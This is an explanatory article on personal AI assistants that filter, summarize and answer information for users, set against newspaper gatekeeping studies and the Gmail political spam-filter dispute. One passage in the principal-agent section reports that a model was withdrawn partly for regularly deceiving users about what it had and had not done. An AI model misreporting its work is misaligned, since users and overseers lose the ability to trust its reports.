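# Personal AI intermediaries and fully AI-filtered information environments

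## What a personal AI intermediary does

A personal AI intermediary is an AI system that selects, summarizes, frames or answers incoming information for one person, such as email, news, social media posts, calendar entries or private messages. The person reads what the intermediary passes on, often in its words rather than the sender's. The provider is the company or other body that runs the intermediary and can change how it behaves.

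Secretaries have long done this work for executives, and personalized news services did part of it for the public before AI assistants existed. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made it practical for software to read a whole mailbox and write a new summary of it. Google, Meta and OpenAI all released assistants that do this between September 2025 and December 2026. Some of the demand comes from the volume of mail, which AI adds to. In *How Agents Changed The Way I Manage Email*, Voorhees (2026), the managing editor of the Apple news site MacStories, wrote that earlier trouble with email was nothing compared with that year's "tidal wave" of AI-generated pitches.

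### One morning, 200 items

Suppose a person wakes to 200 new items: 80 emails, 60 news articles, 40 social media posts and 20 private messages. The numbers are invented, but the steps that follow match what providers describe.

The assistant first collects the items, and it can reach only the accounts the person has connected. Meta (2026) lets users of its agent, Muse, choose which apps it connects to and whether it may only read their mail or also send it. If the 20 private messages are in an app the person hasn't connected, they stay out of the morning's brief, but the person will still see them in the app, so little is lost. News from the open web is a harder case because there is no fixed set of items to collect. If the user names no outlets, the provider's search tools and the model determine where the assistant looks.

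The assistant discards 120 of the 180 items it has collected, mostly promotions, newsletters and posts that it rates as unimportant. The person may never know these items existed. They can still find a discarded email in their mailbox, but a skipped article doesn't appear in the brief or anywhere else they are likely to look. The model chooses what to discard based on the provider's training and what it has picked up about the person's goals. The product page for Google's *Daily Brief*, a morning digest, says it scans the user's inbox, calendar and tasks for the things that most need attention. Users can steer the digest with a thumbs up or down, according to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). But they can rate only what they see, so their feedback doesn't cover the items that were left out.

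The model then ranks the remaining 60 items. A newspaper editor's front-page placement or a sender's "urgent" label affects the ranking only as much as the model weights it. The user's stated goals count too. Items near the bottom are still available, but a hurried reader will miss them.

The intermediary then merges items on the same subject. Nine articles about a rail strike, two emails from the rail operator and a news post become a single entry warning that the 9:40 train may not run. Over the morning, 60 items shrink to perhaps 25 entries. If seven of the nine articles expected the strike to go ahead and two reported that talks had resumed, the entry may give the majority version or a blend, and the reader can't easily tell which outlet reported what. Which version appears depends almost entirely on the model. Many people want this kind of merging. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*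 (2026), from the Oxford-based Reuters Institute, reports that 35 percent of people who use chatbots for news gave compiling stories from different outlets as a reason.

Summarizing removes the most text. If the 60 surviving items averaged 300 words, a 400-word brief keeps about 2 percent of their 18,000 words. Google suggests having its agent Gemini Spark check the inbox for updates from the children's school, extract the deadlines and send a daily digest to the user and their partner. The digest would omit a teacher's remark that a child has seemed unhappy, because it is not a deadline. The model applies a criterion the user chose, but the partner, who receives the same digest, may have had no say in choosing it.

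An intermediary chooses the wording of a brief as well as its length. If a landlord writes of "a modest adjustment", the intermediary can report that the rent is going up or that the landlord proposes new terms. Both versions are accurate and equally short, but they leave different impressions, and both omit the landlord's evasive phrasing, which was itself informative. The provider's training sets the default style, though a user can ask for another. The model may also choose the format. Since October 2026, ChatGPT has been able to combine text, visuals and interactive elements and to choose the format automatically, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

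Last, the assistant may reply to messages for the user. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes an agent that could in theory receive a coworker's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the answer on its own. Something close to this already happened in a test recounted in *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The journalist Casey Newton's agent declined a radio show's request because it clashed with his schedule, and it answered questions from a bookkeeper. When a user sees neither the message nor the answer, an exchange takes place in their name without their knowledge. Users set the limits on these replies, within defaults that the provider picks.

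A language model can carry out several of these steps in one pass, in which case even the provider may have no record of which step removed a particular item.

### Search engines, feeds and chatbots

A search engine answers a query with a ranked list of sources for the person to open. A social media feed is personalized and arrives without a query, but it draws on one platform's posts and leaves their wording unchanged. Chatbots write their own answers from many sources, but basic ones do so only when asked. In *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), OpenAI announced an early feature that prepared daily updates unprompted, explaining that asking and answering is "limited by what you know to ask for".

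A personal AI intermediary starts the conversation, draws on many sources at once and rewrites what it finds. This can make omissions harder to notice. Someone who asks a chatbot a question has some chance of noticing that the answer missed the point, but when an intermediary sends a morning brief unprompted, a missing item doesn't look like a failure to answer.

These categories overlap in practice. Google now puts AI-written overviews in its search results, though it leaves them out for certain news queries, and the ChatGPT app is both a chatbot and an intermediary.

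### Degrees of filtering

How much an assistant's choices matter depends on what else the person sees.

| Degree | What the software does | What the person still sees directly | Example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam folder | Sets suspected junk aside | All other mail in the senders' words, and the folder itself | Ordinary email services |
| Ranking | Changes the order of items | The originals, as far down as the person scrolls | Social media feeds |
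| Digest beside the originals | Selects, merges and rewords | The inbox and news sites, which the person goes on reading | Daily Brief, ChatGPT's scheduled tasks |
| Digest in place of the originals | Selects, merges and rewords | Only what the person goes back to look up | Muse or Dots running an inbox |
| Digest with replies | Also answers some messages | Neither side of some exchanges | A Dot with permission to answer mail |
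| Full filtering | Handles nearly everything from outside the person's own surroundings | Their own surroundings | None |

The same software can provide a digest that supplements a user's inbox or replaces it, depending on whether the user still opens the mail.

Google's *Help boost your daily productivity with CC* (2025) introduced an experimental agent that emailed users a single summary each morning, drawn from Gmail, Calendar, Drive and the wider web. In 2026 CC became Daily Brief, at first for paying subscribers in the United States. Google had made it free by September, according to Droid Life's *Google Makes Gemini's Daily Brief a Free Feature* (2026). Users opt in, and the assistant gathers urgent updates from Gmail and upcoming events from their calendar. Google wants the brief to be the user's "first stop every day".

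ChatGPT's scheduled tasks are more general. OpenAI's release notes for business customers, *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis* (2026), describe tasks that run once, repeat on a schedule or trigger, or monitor for changes. Since late September, a change in a connected app can also start an automation. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT prepares a summary whenever new information arrives in a channel the user asked it to follow.

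Dots, which OpenAI launched on September 29, 2026, are agents that keep working between conversations, each on its own cloud computer. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they "find ways to help before you ask", for instance by noticing that an internet bill has gone up. A Dot can also text its user unprompted. At first, personal accounts needed a plan costing at least $100 a month. In *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, Keverenge (2026) reported that OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan on December 2 and that Dots would soon have their own email addresses, so that users can copy them into a thread.

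Muse, launched three weeks before Dots, is free for most uses. It makes suggestions unprompted, and Keverenge notes that it can flag emails its user might have missed. Meta says it does not give its advertising systems people's conversations with Muse or the data on the agent's machine.

None of these products filters all the information its users receive. They work mainly on mail, calendars, errands and purchases, and their users still have televisions, feeds and colleagues. Full filtering may differ in kind from partial filtering because it leaves users no outside source to compare against.

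### How many people use them

Google reported at its 2026 developer conference that more than 900 million people use the Gemini app each month, but that figure covers all uses of the app and is little help in estimating how many people read a daily brief. The figure for Muse is more relevant. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), though this doesn't show how many rely on it every morning.

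The best figures on news come from the Digital News Report (Reuters Institute, 2026), which is based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7 percent in 2025 to 10 percent in 2026, but only 1 percent of respondents call AI their main source of news. Seventeen percent of the youngest age group use chatbots for news, compared with 5 percent of the oldest. Use is highest among people who already follow the news closely.

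Far more people still get news from older sources than from chatbots. Social media and video networks reach 54 percent of respondents with news, television 52 percent, and news organizations' own sites and apps 51 percent, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Adding chatbots to the social and video networks raises their share only to 56 percent, which suggests that most people who get news from a chatbot also get it from those networks.

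These figures probably describe chatbots better than intermediaries, because the chapter covers standalone chatbots and their most common use, reported by 42 percent of users, is asking a follow-up question. Getting the latest news (35 percent) and summarizing it (34 percent) are closer to what an intermediary does. Trust in news from AI is much higher among chatbot users (44 percent) than among non-users (17 percent).

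### The principal-agent problem

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, who knows more about how the task went and may have other aims. Users of a personal AI intermediary face this problem because they cannot read everything themselves, so they delegate the task and cannot check the result.

If one of the 120 discarded items was an important email, a person who opens ten of them at random has a one-in-twelve chance of finding it. To be sure of finding it, they would have to look through all 120, which is the work they wanted to hand over. Spot checks over several weeks would give them a fair idea of how often the assistant errs, but would rarely find that particular email. The checks also wouldn't easily show why the assistant discarded it, since an honest mistake looks the same from outside as a choice that served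 the provider.

The safeguards providers advertise mostly cover actions. Muse requests approval before sending an email or making a purchase, Google designed Spark to do the same, and OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they choose what the agent can do on its own. Users have no comparable way to approve what an agent leaves out, and it is hard to see how they could, since asking them to approve each omission would show them the omitted item. Meta promises an audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do, but does not specify whether the trail lists what the agent read and left out.

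In *Blame My AI Agent* (2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler describes handing the inbox over to Muse, Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet, each of which supplies a morning summary of the main news and key emails. Siegler kept reading the inbox at first, but stopped after a few months because the agents seemed very good at identifying what mattered. This is one enthusiast's experience. Once a user stops reading the inbox, a missed email comes to light only if the sender writes again or something goes wrong. Siegler still rejects every reply the agents draft, but wants to know what they would write in the user's name, and can at least read the drafts. Using three assistants provides a partial check, since one may report what another left out, but it would not catch an item that all three omitted.

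Links to sources let readers check a summary against the original, but they don't show which other stories the assistant left out. Across 27 markets, 4 percent of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from AI to the original news source, compared with 19 percent from search and 17 percent from social media. The gap mostly reflects how few people use chatbots for news. Only 9 percent do so in those markets, which implies that somewhat under half of users click through regularly, if their own reports are accurate. Chatbot users are also more likely than people coming from search or social media to say that they click to verify.

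That leaves the agent's own account of its work, which is not always true. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots launched the next day on the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned.

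## Gatekeeping: from human editors to AI filters

Editors chose the news for newspaper readers long before AI assistants existed, and researchers have studied these editors as "gatekeepers" since the 1940s. Gatekeeping means deciding which of many available items reach an audience. Some scholars define it more broadly, such as Wallace (2017), whose revision of the theory for digital news includes control over how social reality is framed. The narrower definition is more useful for comparing an editor with an assistant because it separates rejecting an item from rewording it, and an assistant rewords far more than an editor does.

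### Lewin's kitchens and Mr. Gates

The psychologist Kurt Lewin developed the idea of gatekeeping by studying food. *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943) draws on interviews with 107 housewives in a Midwestern town. Lewin reasoned that families eat most of what reaches the table, so explaining what people eat means explaining how food gets there. Food moves step by step through channels such as the shop or the garden, and a gatekeeper decides whether it enters a channel and moves along it. In these families the wife controlled every channel except the garden. The forces on the two sides of a gate can differ. A high price discourages the wife from buying meat, but once she has bought it, the same price makes her careful not to waste it.

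In 1947 Lewin remarked that news travels through channels, past gates controlled either by impartial rules or by people with the power to decide. David Manning White, a journalism researcher who knew Lewin, studied one such person in *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950). "Mr. Gates" was the wire editor of a morning paper that sold about 30,000 copies in an industrial Midwestern city. He chose its national and international news from the copy of three wire services, agencies that supply stories to many newspapers. For a week in February 1949 he put every rejected dispatch in a box instead of throwing it away. At one each morning, after the pages were finished, he went through the box and wrote on each piece why he had rejected it, if he could remember.

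Mr. Gates received about 12,000 column inches that week and used 1,297, so he discarded roughly nine-tenths. He rejected one story with the note "He's too Red" and 18 with "B.S." He also admitted to a prejudice against "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome", and when all three services carried a Catholic cardinal's complaint about news coverage, he rejected every version. White concluded that the selection of news is "highly subjective".

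Most of the 1,333 reasons in White's own count were mundane. Lack of space or late arrival accounted for 640 (48 percent), and in another 172 cases Mr. Gates was waiting for the story to develop. About 120 (9 percent) were expressions of distaste or blanket refusals, such as "slop", "propaganda" or "never use this". Lack of space wasn't an entirely neutral reason, though, since Mr. Gates decided what filled the space.

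### Routines and wire services

Paul Snider repeated the study with the same editor in 1966. Spetz's summary for a Swedish government agency, *På återbesök hos Mr. Gates* (1967), reports that the share of copy used had risen from 10.8 to 32 percent. Mr. Gates described his tastes much as before, but his supply of news had changed. He now had one wire service instead of three, received much less copy, and could no longer pick the best-written version of an event. The city's two competing newspapers had also come under one owner.

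*Across the Desk* (Gieber, 1956) had already found that editors' personal taste had little effect on which stories they ran. Gieber interviewed and observed the wire editors of 16 Wisconsin dailies, all of which took only the Associated Press (AP). The editors worked in a hurry, cut stories from the bottom to fit, and seldom judged an item against current events. They ran 51 percent of what the AP sent. Gieber thought the AP was the real selector and the editors mostly passive. The editors expressed their opinions freely, but those opinions rarely affected selection. Their employers' opinions sometimes did. Seven of the 16 editors said their superiors disliked news that would antagonize local businessmen, and that this led them to reject or play down gloomy economic stories.

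Whitney and Becker (1982), in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, tested how far the supply of wire stories shapes editors' choices. They asked 46 newspaper and television editors in Ohio to pick 21 stories from each of two files of 98. One file had 14 stories in each of seven categories, while the other copied the uneven mix of a real wire, from 5 labor stories to 24 international ones. When political stories rose from 14 to 21 percent of the file, they rose from 10 to 22 percent of the editors' choices. Labor stories fell in much the same way. The exception was international news, which made up a much smaller share of the editors' choices than of the realistic file. Whitney and Becker concluded that newsrooms accept the wire's mix uncritically. That may be a little strong, because someone picking at random would also take more political stories from a file that held more of them. But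 the editors clearly didn't apply a fixed idea of the right mix regardless of what came in.

AURA Lab's *Gatekeeping (Gatekeeping Theory)*, a university guide, explains that Pamela Shoemaker and Tim Vos later sorted such influences into five levels: the individual, work routines, the organization, outside institutions and the wider social system. Mr. Gates's feelings about Rome are an influence at the individual level, and his full pages at 11 p.m. are part of his work routine.

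*The Roots of a Sociology of News* (Reese and Ballinger, 2001) argues that White made the wire editor look more powerful than he was, because the editor chose among stories that were already much alike. A language model's power is easy to overstate in the same way. Its leanings attract attention, but the search tool that supplies its sources may matter more. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. More than 70 percent of the errors came from retrieving the wrong source or failing to find the relevant content. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer.

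### Gatekeeping on the web and in language models

The web weakened editors' control over what people read, because anyone could publish or share a story. In Karine Barzilai-Nahon's theory of network gatekeeping, as snurb.info (2009) reported from a conference talk, users are sometimes gatekeepers and sometimes subject to someone else's gatekeeping. The media scholar Axel Bruns popularized the word "gatewatching" for the related habit of watching what news outlets and other sources publish and pointing others to whatever seems worth reading. Gatewatchers can draw attention to a story but can't stop it from circulating.

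An assistant can't stop a story from circulating either, but it can keep the story from its user. White thought the wire editor was in many respects the most important gatekeeper because he came last and could undo the work of everyone before him by rejecting a story. For a person who reads only an assistant's morning brief, the assistant now comes last, after the reporter, the wire service, the editor and the search engine.

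Since 2025 researchers have begun to study language models much as White studied Mr. Gates. Hossain and Ekdale (2026), in *ChatGPT as journalistic gatekeeper*, asked ChatGPT every day for 60 days to summarize political news from the United States and Bangladesh and to explain its choice of sources. ChatGPT relied most on wire services and Wikipedia, and it preferred American outlets to Bangladeshi ones. It named five criteria for both countries, including relevance and credibility, and a sixth, balance between global and local sources, only for Bangladesh. The sources it used are better evidence than its explanations, because a model's account of its choices may not describe how it made them. Mr. Gates's notes share this weakness to a lesser degree, because he wrote them after his shift.

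Other studies examine which sources AI systems cite. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analyzed more than 366,000 citations and found that 9 percent led to news sources, most of them to a small number of outlets. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answering questions in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For those readers, English Wikipedia partly filled the role that the AP had played in Wisconsin.

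### How an assistant differs from an editor

Mr. Gates made the same front page for everyone who bought the paper, so neighbors could argue about it and researchers could measure how much space each story got. An AI assistant makes a separate edition for each person, and usually nobody else sees it.

Newspapers also have someone who can be held responsible for mistakes. Several media professionals interviewed for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (Yu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) said that a human author or editor must answer for errors in AI-assisted journalism. The EU's AI Act relies on a similar idea. It requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. The user of a morning brief knows which company provides it, but probably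 no one at that company ever looked at the story it left out.

Professional norms distinguish human editors from AI assistants less clearly. Mr. Gates believed readers were entitled both to news that pleased them and to news that told them what was going on in the world, and an editor whom Yu and colleagues interviewed defended "the things that everyone has to know". A personal assistant has no obvious reason to try to tell people such things, since its job is to serve one person's goals. But editors apply their norms unevenly. In the *Public Service Algorithm* (2025), 30 experienced editors rated articles and disagreed about what criteria such as "diversity" meant, even with written guidelines.

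Rival news outlets put pressure on editors. White wondered whether a wire editor could play down a story that the local radio station and papers from nearby cities were featuring prominently. Assistants have competitors too. Suzgun and colleagues found that different chatbots draw on noticeably different sources, so another assistant might well carry a story that one leaves out, but most users will never see another assistant's brief.

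The last difference is that AI filters can rewrite articles. Gieber's editors shortened copy and wrote headlines but otherwise left the AP's sentences alone. Yu and colleagues had four language models adapt 12 news articles for five audiences, producing 480 versions. On average, the versions kept about 75 percent of the facts that a researcher and a journalist had marked as essential, though none of the omissions changed an article's main idea. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised this share by only about five percentage points. The omitted facts also varied by audience. When one model adapted a report on turning vacant buildings into affordable housing, its version for young people omitted that safety requirements would stay in force, while its version for readers with limited German kept this fact.

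### One scandal, left out twice

Suppose a council leader steers a building contract to a relative, and the local newspaper decides not to print the story. The reporter, some colleagues and the sources still know about it, and any of them can take it elsewhere. The *Chicago Journalism Review*, for instance, ran an article headlined "Sun-Times Kills Exposé of Swibel Renewal Deal", reprinted in *Media Casebook* (Sandman and colleagues, 1972). Bosses can also notice when an employee filters the news. White told Reese and Ballinger about a summer on a copy desk spent trimming a conservative columnist whom White disliked, until the managing editor remarked that the columns had been getting shorter. But if everyone in the newsroom keeps quiet and the town has no other news outlet, residents may never hear about the contract.

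Now suppose the newspaper does print the story, but a resident's assistant leaves it out of the morning brief. This is in one way a much smaller failure, because the article is on the newspaper's website and a neighbor may mention it. But no reporter or editor knows that this resident missed it, because the newspaper's staff can see only how many people visited the page. A sender who reaches millions of inboxes can look for a pattern in what gets filtered, as US political campaigns did with Gmail's spam filter, but a small newsroom would find that hard. The resident is the least likely to notice the omission, because the brief would look the same if there were no scandal to report.

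Yu and colleagues documented something close to this in October 2026. The German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV had published a free online article about industrial groundwater use. The researchers asked three AI systems how long one plant's water permit would last and how much water it allowed. GPT-6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 could not find the figures, and Gemini 3 gave wrong ones, putting the allowance at 450,000 cubic meters a year instead of 1.3 million. All three answered correctly when given the article's address. The researchers could spot the misses because they started from the article. This single case does not show how often such misses happen.

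The reason for the omission also affects how it can be detected. If the assistant skipped the scandal because this resident never reads about the council, the neighbor's assistant may still report it. If the provider's search tool doesn't reach the local paper, everyone in town who uses that assistant misses the story, and comparing briefs with the neighbor won't reveal the gap. An outside auditor could catch this by opening test accounts and checking whether known local stories appear.

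### Were editors a better check?

Studies of human editors give reasons to doubt that AI filters would be worse. Mr. Gates rejected nine-tenths of the news, some of it because of his personal dislikes. The editors Gieber studied passed along whatever the AP recommended, and one said he didn't "give a damn for the public". Readers in a town with one newspaper could not see what it had left out, and an assistant's users have the same problem. An assistant might do better than an editor, since it is not limited by page space or a print deadline and can search far beyond one wire service. One journalist told Yu and colleagues that reporters also fall into routines, such as repeatedly calling the same experts, and the researchers saw signs that AI can widen the range of sources.

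Most of this is fair, but even when editors chose badly, other people could catch their omissions, because newspapers' choices were public and differed from paper to paper. In a 1959 study that Whitney and Becker cite, Guido Stempel compared six small Michigan dailies and found that only 8 of 764 wire stories had run in all of them. A story that one paper dropped had often appeared in another, where a reader, a rival or a researcher could find it. This check was weak in towns with a single paper, and it couldn't reveal anything the wire services themselves had missed.

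Assistants could offer a different check by keeping a record of everything they read and left out. White learned what Mr. Gates had rejected only because the editor agreed to save the rejected stories in a box for a week and stay late each night. Software could keep such a record every day at little cost, and a user or an auditor could search it for the council story. However, the record would not include articles that the assistant's search tool never found, like CORRECTIV's.

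## Spam filters and the dispute over political email

The spam filter was the first AI intermediary in mass use. It learned from examples which emails a person probably didn't want and moved them to a separate folder before the person saw them. Because the rejected emails stay in that folder, outsiders can count them. In the United States, one such count led to a long dispute over whether Gmail favors Democrats.

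### How a Bayesian filter sorts mail

A Bayesian filter uses the words in an email to estimate the probability that it is spam. Mehran Sahami and colleagues described such a filter in 1998, and Paul Graham described another in 2002. The filter starts from mail that people have already sorted and counts how often each word appears in the spam and in the wanted mail. For an email containing the words w₁ and w₂, Bayes' rule gives:

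P(S | w₁, w₂) = P(S) × P(w₁ | S) × P(w₂ | S) ÷ [P(S) × P(w₁ | S) × P(w₂ | S) + P(G) × P(w₁ | G) × P(w₂ | G)]

S stands for spam and G for good, or wanted, mail. P(S) is the share of all mail that is spam, and P(w₁ | S) is the share of spam that contains the first word. Suppose a person has sorted 1,000 emails of each kind, with these invented counts:

| Word | Spam emails containing it | Wanted emails containing it |
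|---|---|---|
| donate | 200 | 20 |
| deadline | 100 | 50 |
| Tuesday | 20 | 100 |

A new email contains "donate" and "deadline". The spam side of the formula is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the wanted side is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. P(S) and P(G) are equal here, so they cancel out, and the probability of spam is 0.02 ÷ 0.021, or about 95 percent. If the email also contains "Tuesday", the spam side becomes 0.0004 and the wanted side 0.0001, and the probability falls to 80 percent.

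Multiplying the numbers in this way assumes that words appear independently of each other within each kind of mail, which is not true. Fundraisers often use "donate" and "deadline" together, so the filter counts much the same evidence twice and produces a probability too close to 0 or 1.

The filter also needs a threshold, a probability of spam above which an email goes to the spam folder. With a threshold of 90 percent, the first version of the email goes to spam and the second reaches the inbox. Raising the threshold saves more wanted mail but lets more spam through, so the right setting depends on how bad each mistake is. If losing a wanted email is nine times as bad as seeing a piece of spam, the filter should send an email to spam only when it is more than nine times as likely to be spam as to be wanted, which means a probability above 90 percent. If the loss is 99 times as bad, the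 threshold rises to 99 percent. A regular donor and someone who ignores politics would choose different thresholds for campaign mail, but a provider usually picks one for everybody.

The formula doesn't refer to any political party, but a filter can still learn to treat a candidate's name or slogan as a sign of spam if enough of the people who sorted the mail marked that candidate's emails as spam.

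Modern filters also check whether the sender is who it claims to be, whether its web domain is on a shared blocklist, and how often recipients complain. According to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, senders can see what percentage of their messages Gmail users manually mark as spam. Google tells bulk senders to keep that figure below 0.30 percent, or three complaints per 1,000 emails, so a few recipients can affect whether everyone else gets the mail.

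### The North Carolina State study

In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested how Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo treated campaign mail during the 2020 US election. The researchers, computer scientists at North Carolina State University, created 102 accounts, 34 on each service, and signed them up for mail from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. They collected 318,108 emails from July through November 2020. Varying the account holders' invented ages, genders and ethnicities made no difference to the results.

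The researchers left 66 of the accounts untouched. On these, Gmail sent 67.6 percent of Republican emails to spam, compared with 8.2 percent of Democratic ones. Outlook sent 95.8 percent of Democratic emails to spam and 75.4 percent of Republican ones. Yahoo also filtered more Democratic emails than Republican ones, by 14.2 percentage points.

Gmail had the widest gap in percentage points, but Outlook looks more lopsided when delivery rates are compared as a ratio. Outlook delivered 24.6 percent of Republican emails and 4.2 percent of Democratic ones, a ratio of almost six to one. Gmail's ratio was just under three to one in favor of Democrats.

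The two parties write different emails, which might explain the gaps. The researchers tested this with propensity score matching. For Gmail, they built a statistical model that used an email's features to estimate the probability that it was Republican. They then paired each Republican email with a Democratic one that had nearly the same probability and dropped any email without a close match. One round used ten features, such as length, readability, capital letters and number of links. Six others used counts of words typical of certain topics, such as fundraising or political issues.

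Among the matched pairs, the gap in Gmail stayed above 40 points in every round, though it should have mostly disappeared if form or topic explained it. It shrank most, by about 17 points, in the round on campaigns and events. Gmail had filtered almost all Republican emails about Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and his state, South Carolina. Democrats had sent few emails on those topics, so most of these Republican emails had no match and were left out of the comparison.

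The other 36 accounts tested whether users can change a filter's behavior. On each service, the researchers read every email daily on four accounts, moved everything in the inbox to spam every five days on four more, and moved everything in spam to the inbox on the last four. Gmail's results were as follows:

| Action on the Gmail accounts | Democratic emails in spam | Republican emails in spam |
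|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Reading everything | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Moving inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Moving spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

Gmail adapted quickly when users moved mail but hardly at all when they only read it. Outlook barely responded even when the researchers repeatedly moved mail out of its spam folder. Yahoo became almost even-handed after the researchers moved inbox mail to spam. Iqbal and colleagues found no action they could recommend to users of all three services.

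### What the study shows about cause and intent

The study is good evidence that in 2020 the filters treated the two parties' mail very differently in new accounts, but it does not establish why. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure, and this team had no data on how often other users had reported each campaign or how each campaign had built its mailing list. Suppose campaigns from opposing parties send identical emails, but one writes only to people who signed up, while the other has bought a list of addresses and drawn thousands of complaints. The emails would match perfectly, so if a filter treated them differently because of the complaints, the difference would look like an effect of party.

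The researchers considered one attribute of the sender, the mail server, but left it out because a few large marketing companies sent more than 80 percent of each party's emails, and a filter was unlikely to penalize those companies. That is reasonable for servers, but a campaign's own web domain also has a reputation. Their conclusion that affiliation "appears to play some role" therefore goes a little beyond what the matching supports.

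They wrote that they had no reason to believe the email services had deliberately created the gaps, and suggested that the filters might have learned from voters who marked certain campaigns' emails as spam. Google gave Axios much the same explanation in *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022), saying that its classifications adjust to users' actions and that political affiliation does not affect them.

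Other tests suggest that such gaps can arise and change for reasons that have little to do with party. The Markup (2020) tracked for four months how Gmail sorted political mail sent to one address. Gmail put 63 percent of Pete Buttigieg's emails in the primary inbox but sent more than 90 percent of Bernie Sanders's and Amy Klobuchar's to the promotions tab, although all three were seeking the Democratic nomination. In a later commercial test of seven providers, EmailTooltester found a much smaller partisan gap in Gmail, which filtered 10.6 percent of Republican emails and 4.7 percent of Democratic ones. Yahoo filtered more Republican than Democratic mail, the reverse of 2020.

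### The election commission and the courts

Less than four weeks after the study appeared, three Republican committees filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. The Republican National Committee's *Illegal In-Kind Contributions Made by Google to Biden For President* (2022) argued that filtering Republican mail was an illegal corporate gift to Democrats. It said Gmail marked Republican emails as spam at "more than an 820% higher rate" than Democratic ones. The rate was actually 8.2 times as high, or about 720 percent higher.

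The complaint allowed only two explanations, that Gmail's filter was much worse than its competitors' or that Google was favoring one side. It dismissed Google's point about user preferences, saying the study had tested it. But the study tested only how a filter responds to an account's own user, and complaints from millions of other users could have shaped the filter before the researchers opened their accounts. Eric Goldman, a law professor who considers the bias claim baseless, says the researchers themselves criticized the committee's reading of their work. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, calls that reading a willful misinterpretation.

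The commissioners voted six to none to reject the complaint, according to the FEC's *MUR #7991*. Their lawyers had recommended this in the *First General Counsel's Report* because Google "credibly asserts" that it applies the filter neutrally and for a commercial purpose. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Election Law Blog, reported that the commission considered any skewed results inadvertent. The legal question was why Google ran the filter, so the commission could clear the company without deciding whether the filter treated both parties' mail equally.

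Meanwhile, Google ran a pilot program from September 13, 2022 to January 31, 2023 that let approved campaigns bypass spam detection, according to its *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*. Android Central's *Gmail starts pilot program to exempt political emails from spam filter* explained that Gmail would ask users whether they wanted to keep receiving a campaign's mail and would keep delivering it unless they opted out. More than 100 political committees took part, according to the email company Mailgun. Google said the Republican National Committee (RNC) had not signed up.

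The RNC sued in October 2022 instead. It alleged that Google had diverted RNC emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. Judge Daniel Calabretta dismissed the case, calling the claim of bad faith "pure speculation". The RNC then made new allegations, including that the diversions had stopped once it sued and that its complaint rate was within Google's suggested limits. Calabretta dismissed the case for good in the Eastern District of California's *Republican Nat. Committee v. Google LLC* (2024).

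The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) on January 16, 2026. The RNC had relied partly on a California law on common carriers, businesses that carry people, goods or messages for the public. The judges doubted that the law applies to email. Even if it does, they reasoned, the claim would fail because filtering is a service Google provides to Gmail users, and the RNC was not a Gmail user and did not send its mail through Gmail. Its discrimination claim failed for a similar reason. The judges added that making Google owe senders a duty of care could discourage useful spam filtering. The decision sets no precedent, and it does not settle whether Gmail was biased or whether a Gmail user who lost wanted mail could sue.

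### The WinRed links

By 2025 the dispute had moved from candidates' emails to links to WinRed, the Republicans' main online fundraising platform. That year the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory sent emails that were identical except for the fundraising link. The version linking to ActBlue, the Democrats' equivalent, reached the inbox, while the WinRed version went to spam with a warning, according to the conservative outlet Townhall. This was in one respect a better test than the 2020 matching because the sender and wording were the same. It showed that the link made the difference, but a link can have a bad reputation for reasons other than politics.

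One likely reason is how some Republican campaigns used mailing lists. Anti-spam companies run "spamtraps", unused email addresses that should receive no mail. Mail to a spamtrap suggests that the sender bought a list or collected addresses from websites. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that WinRed emails hit one Estonian company's spamtraps nearly four times as often as ActBlue emails did in the last week of July 2025. The head of SURBL, a Dutch blocklist that had flagged WinRed, said its data showed the same pattern and that SURBL didn't care about the emails' content.

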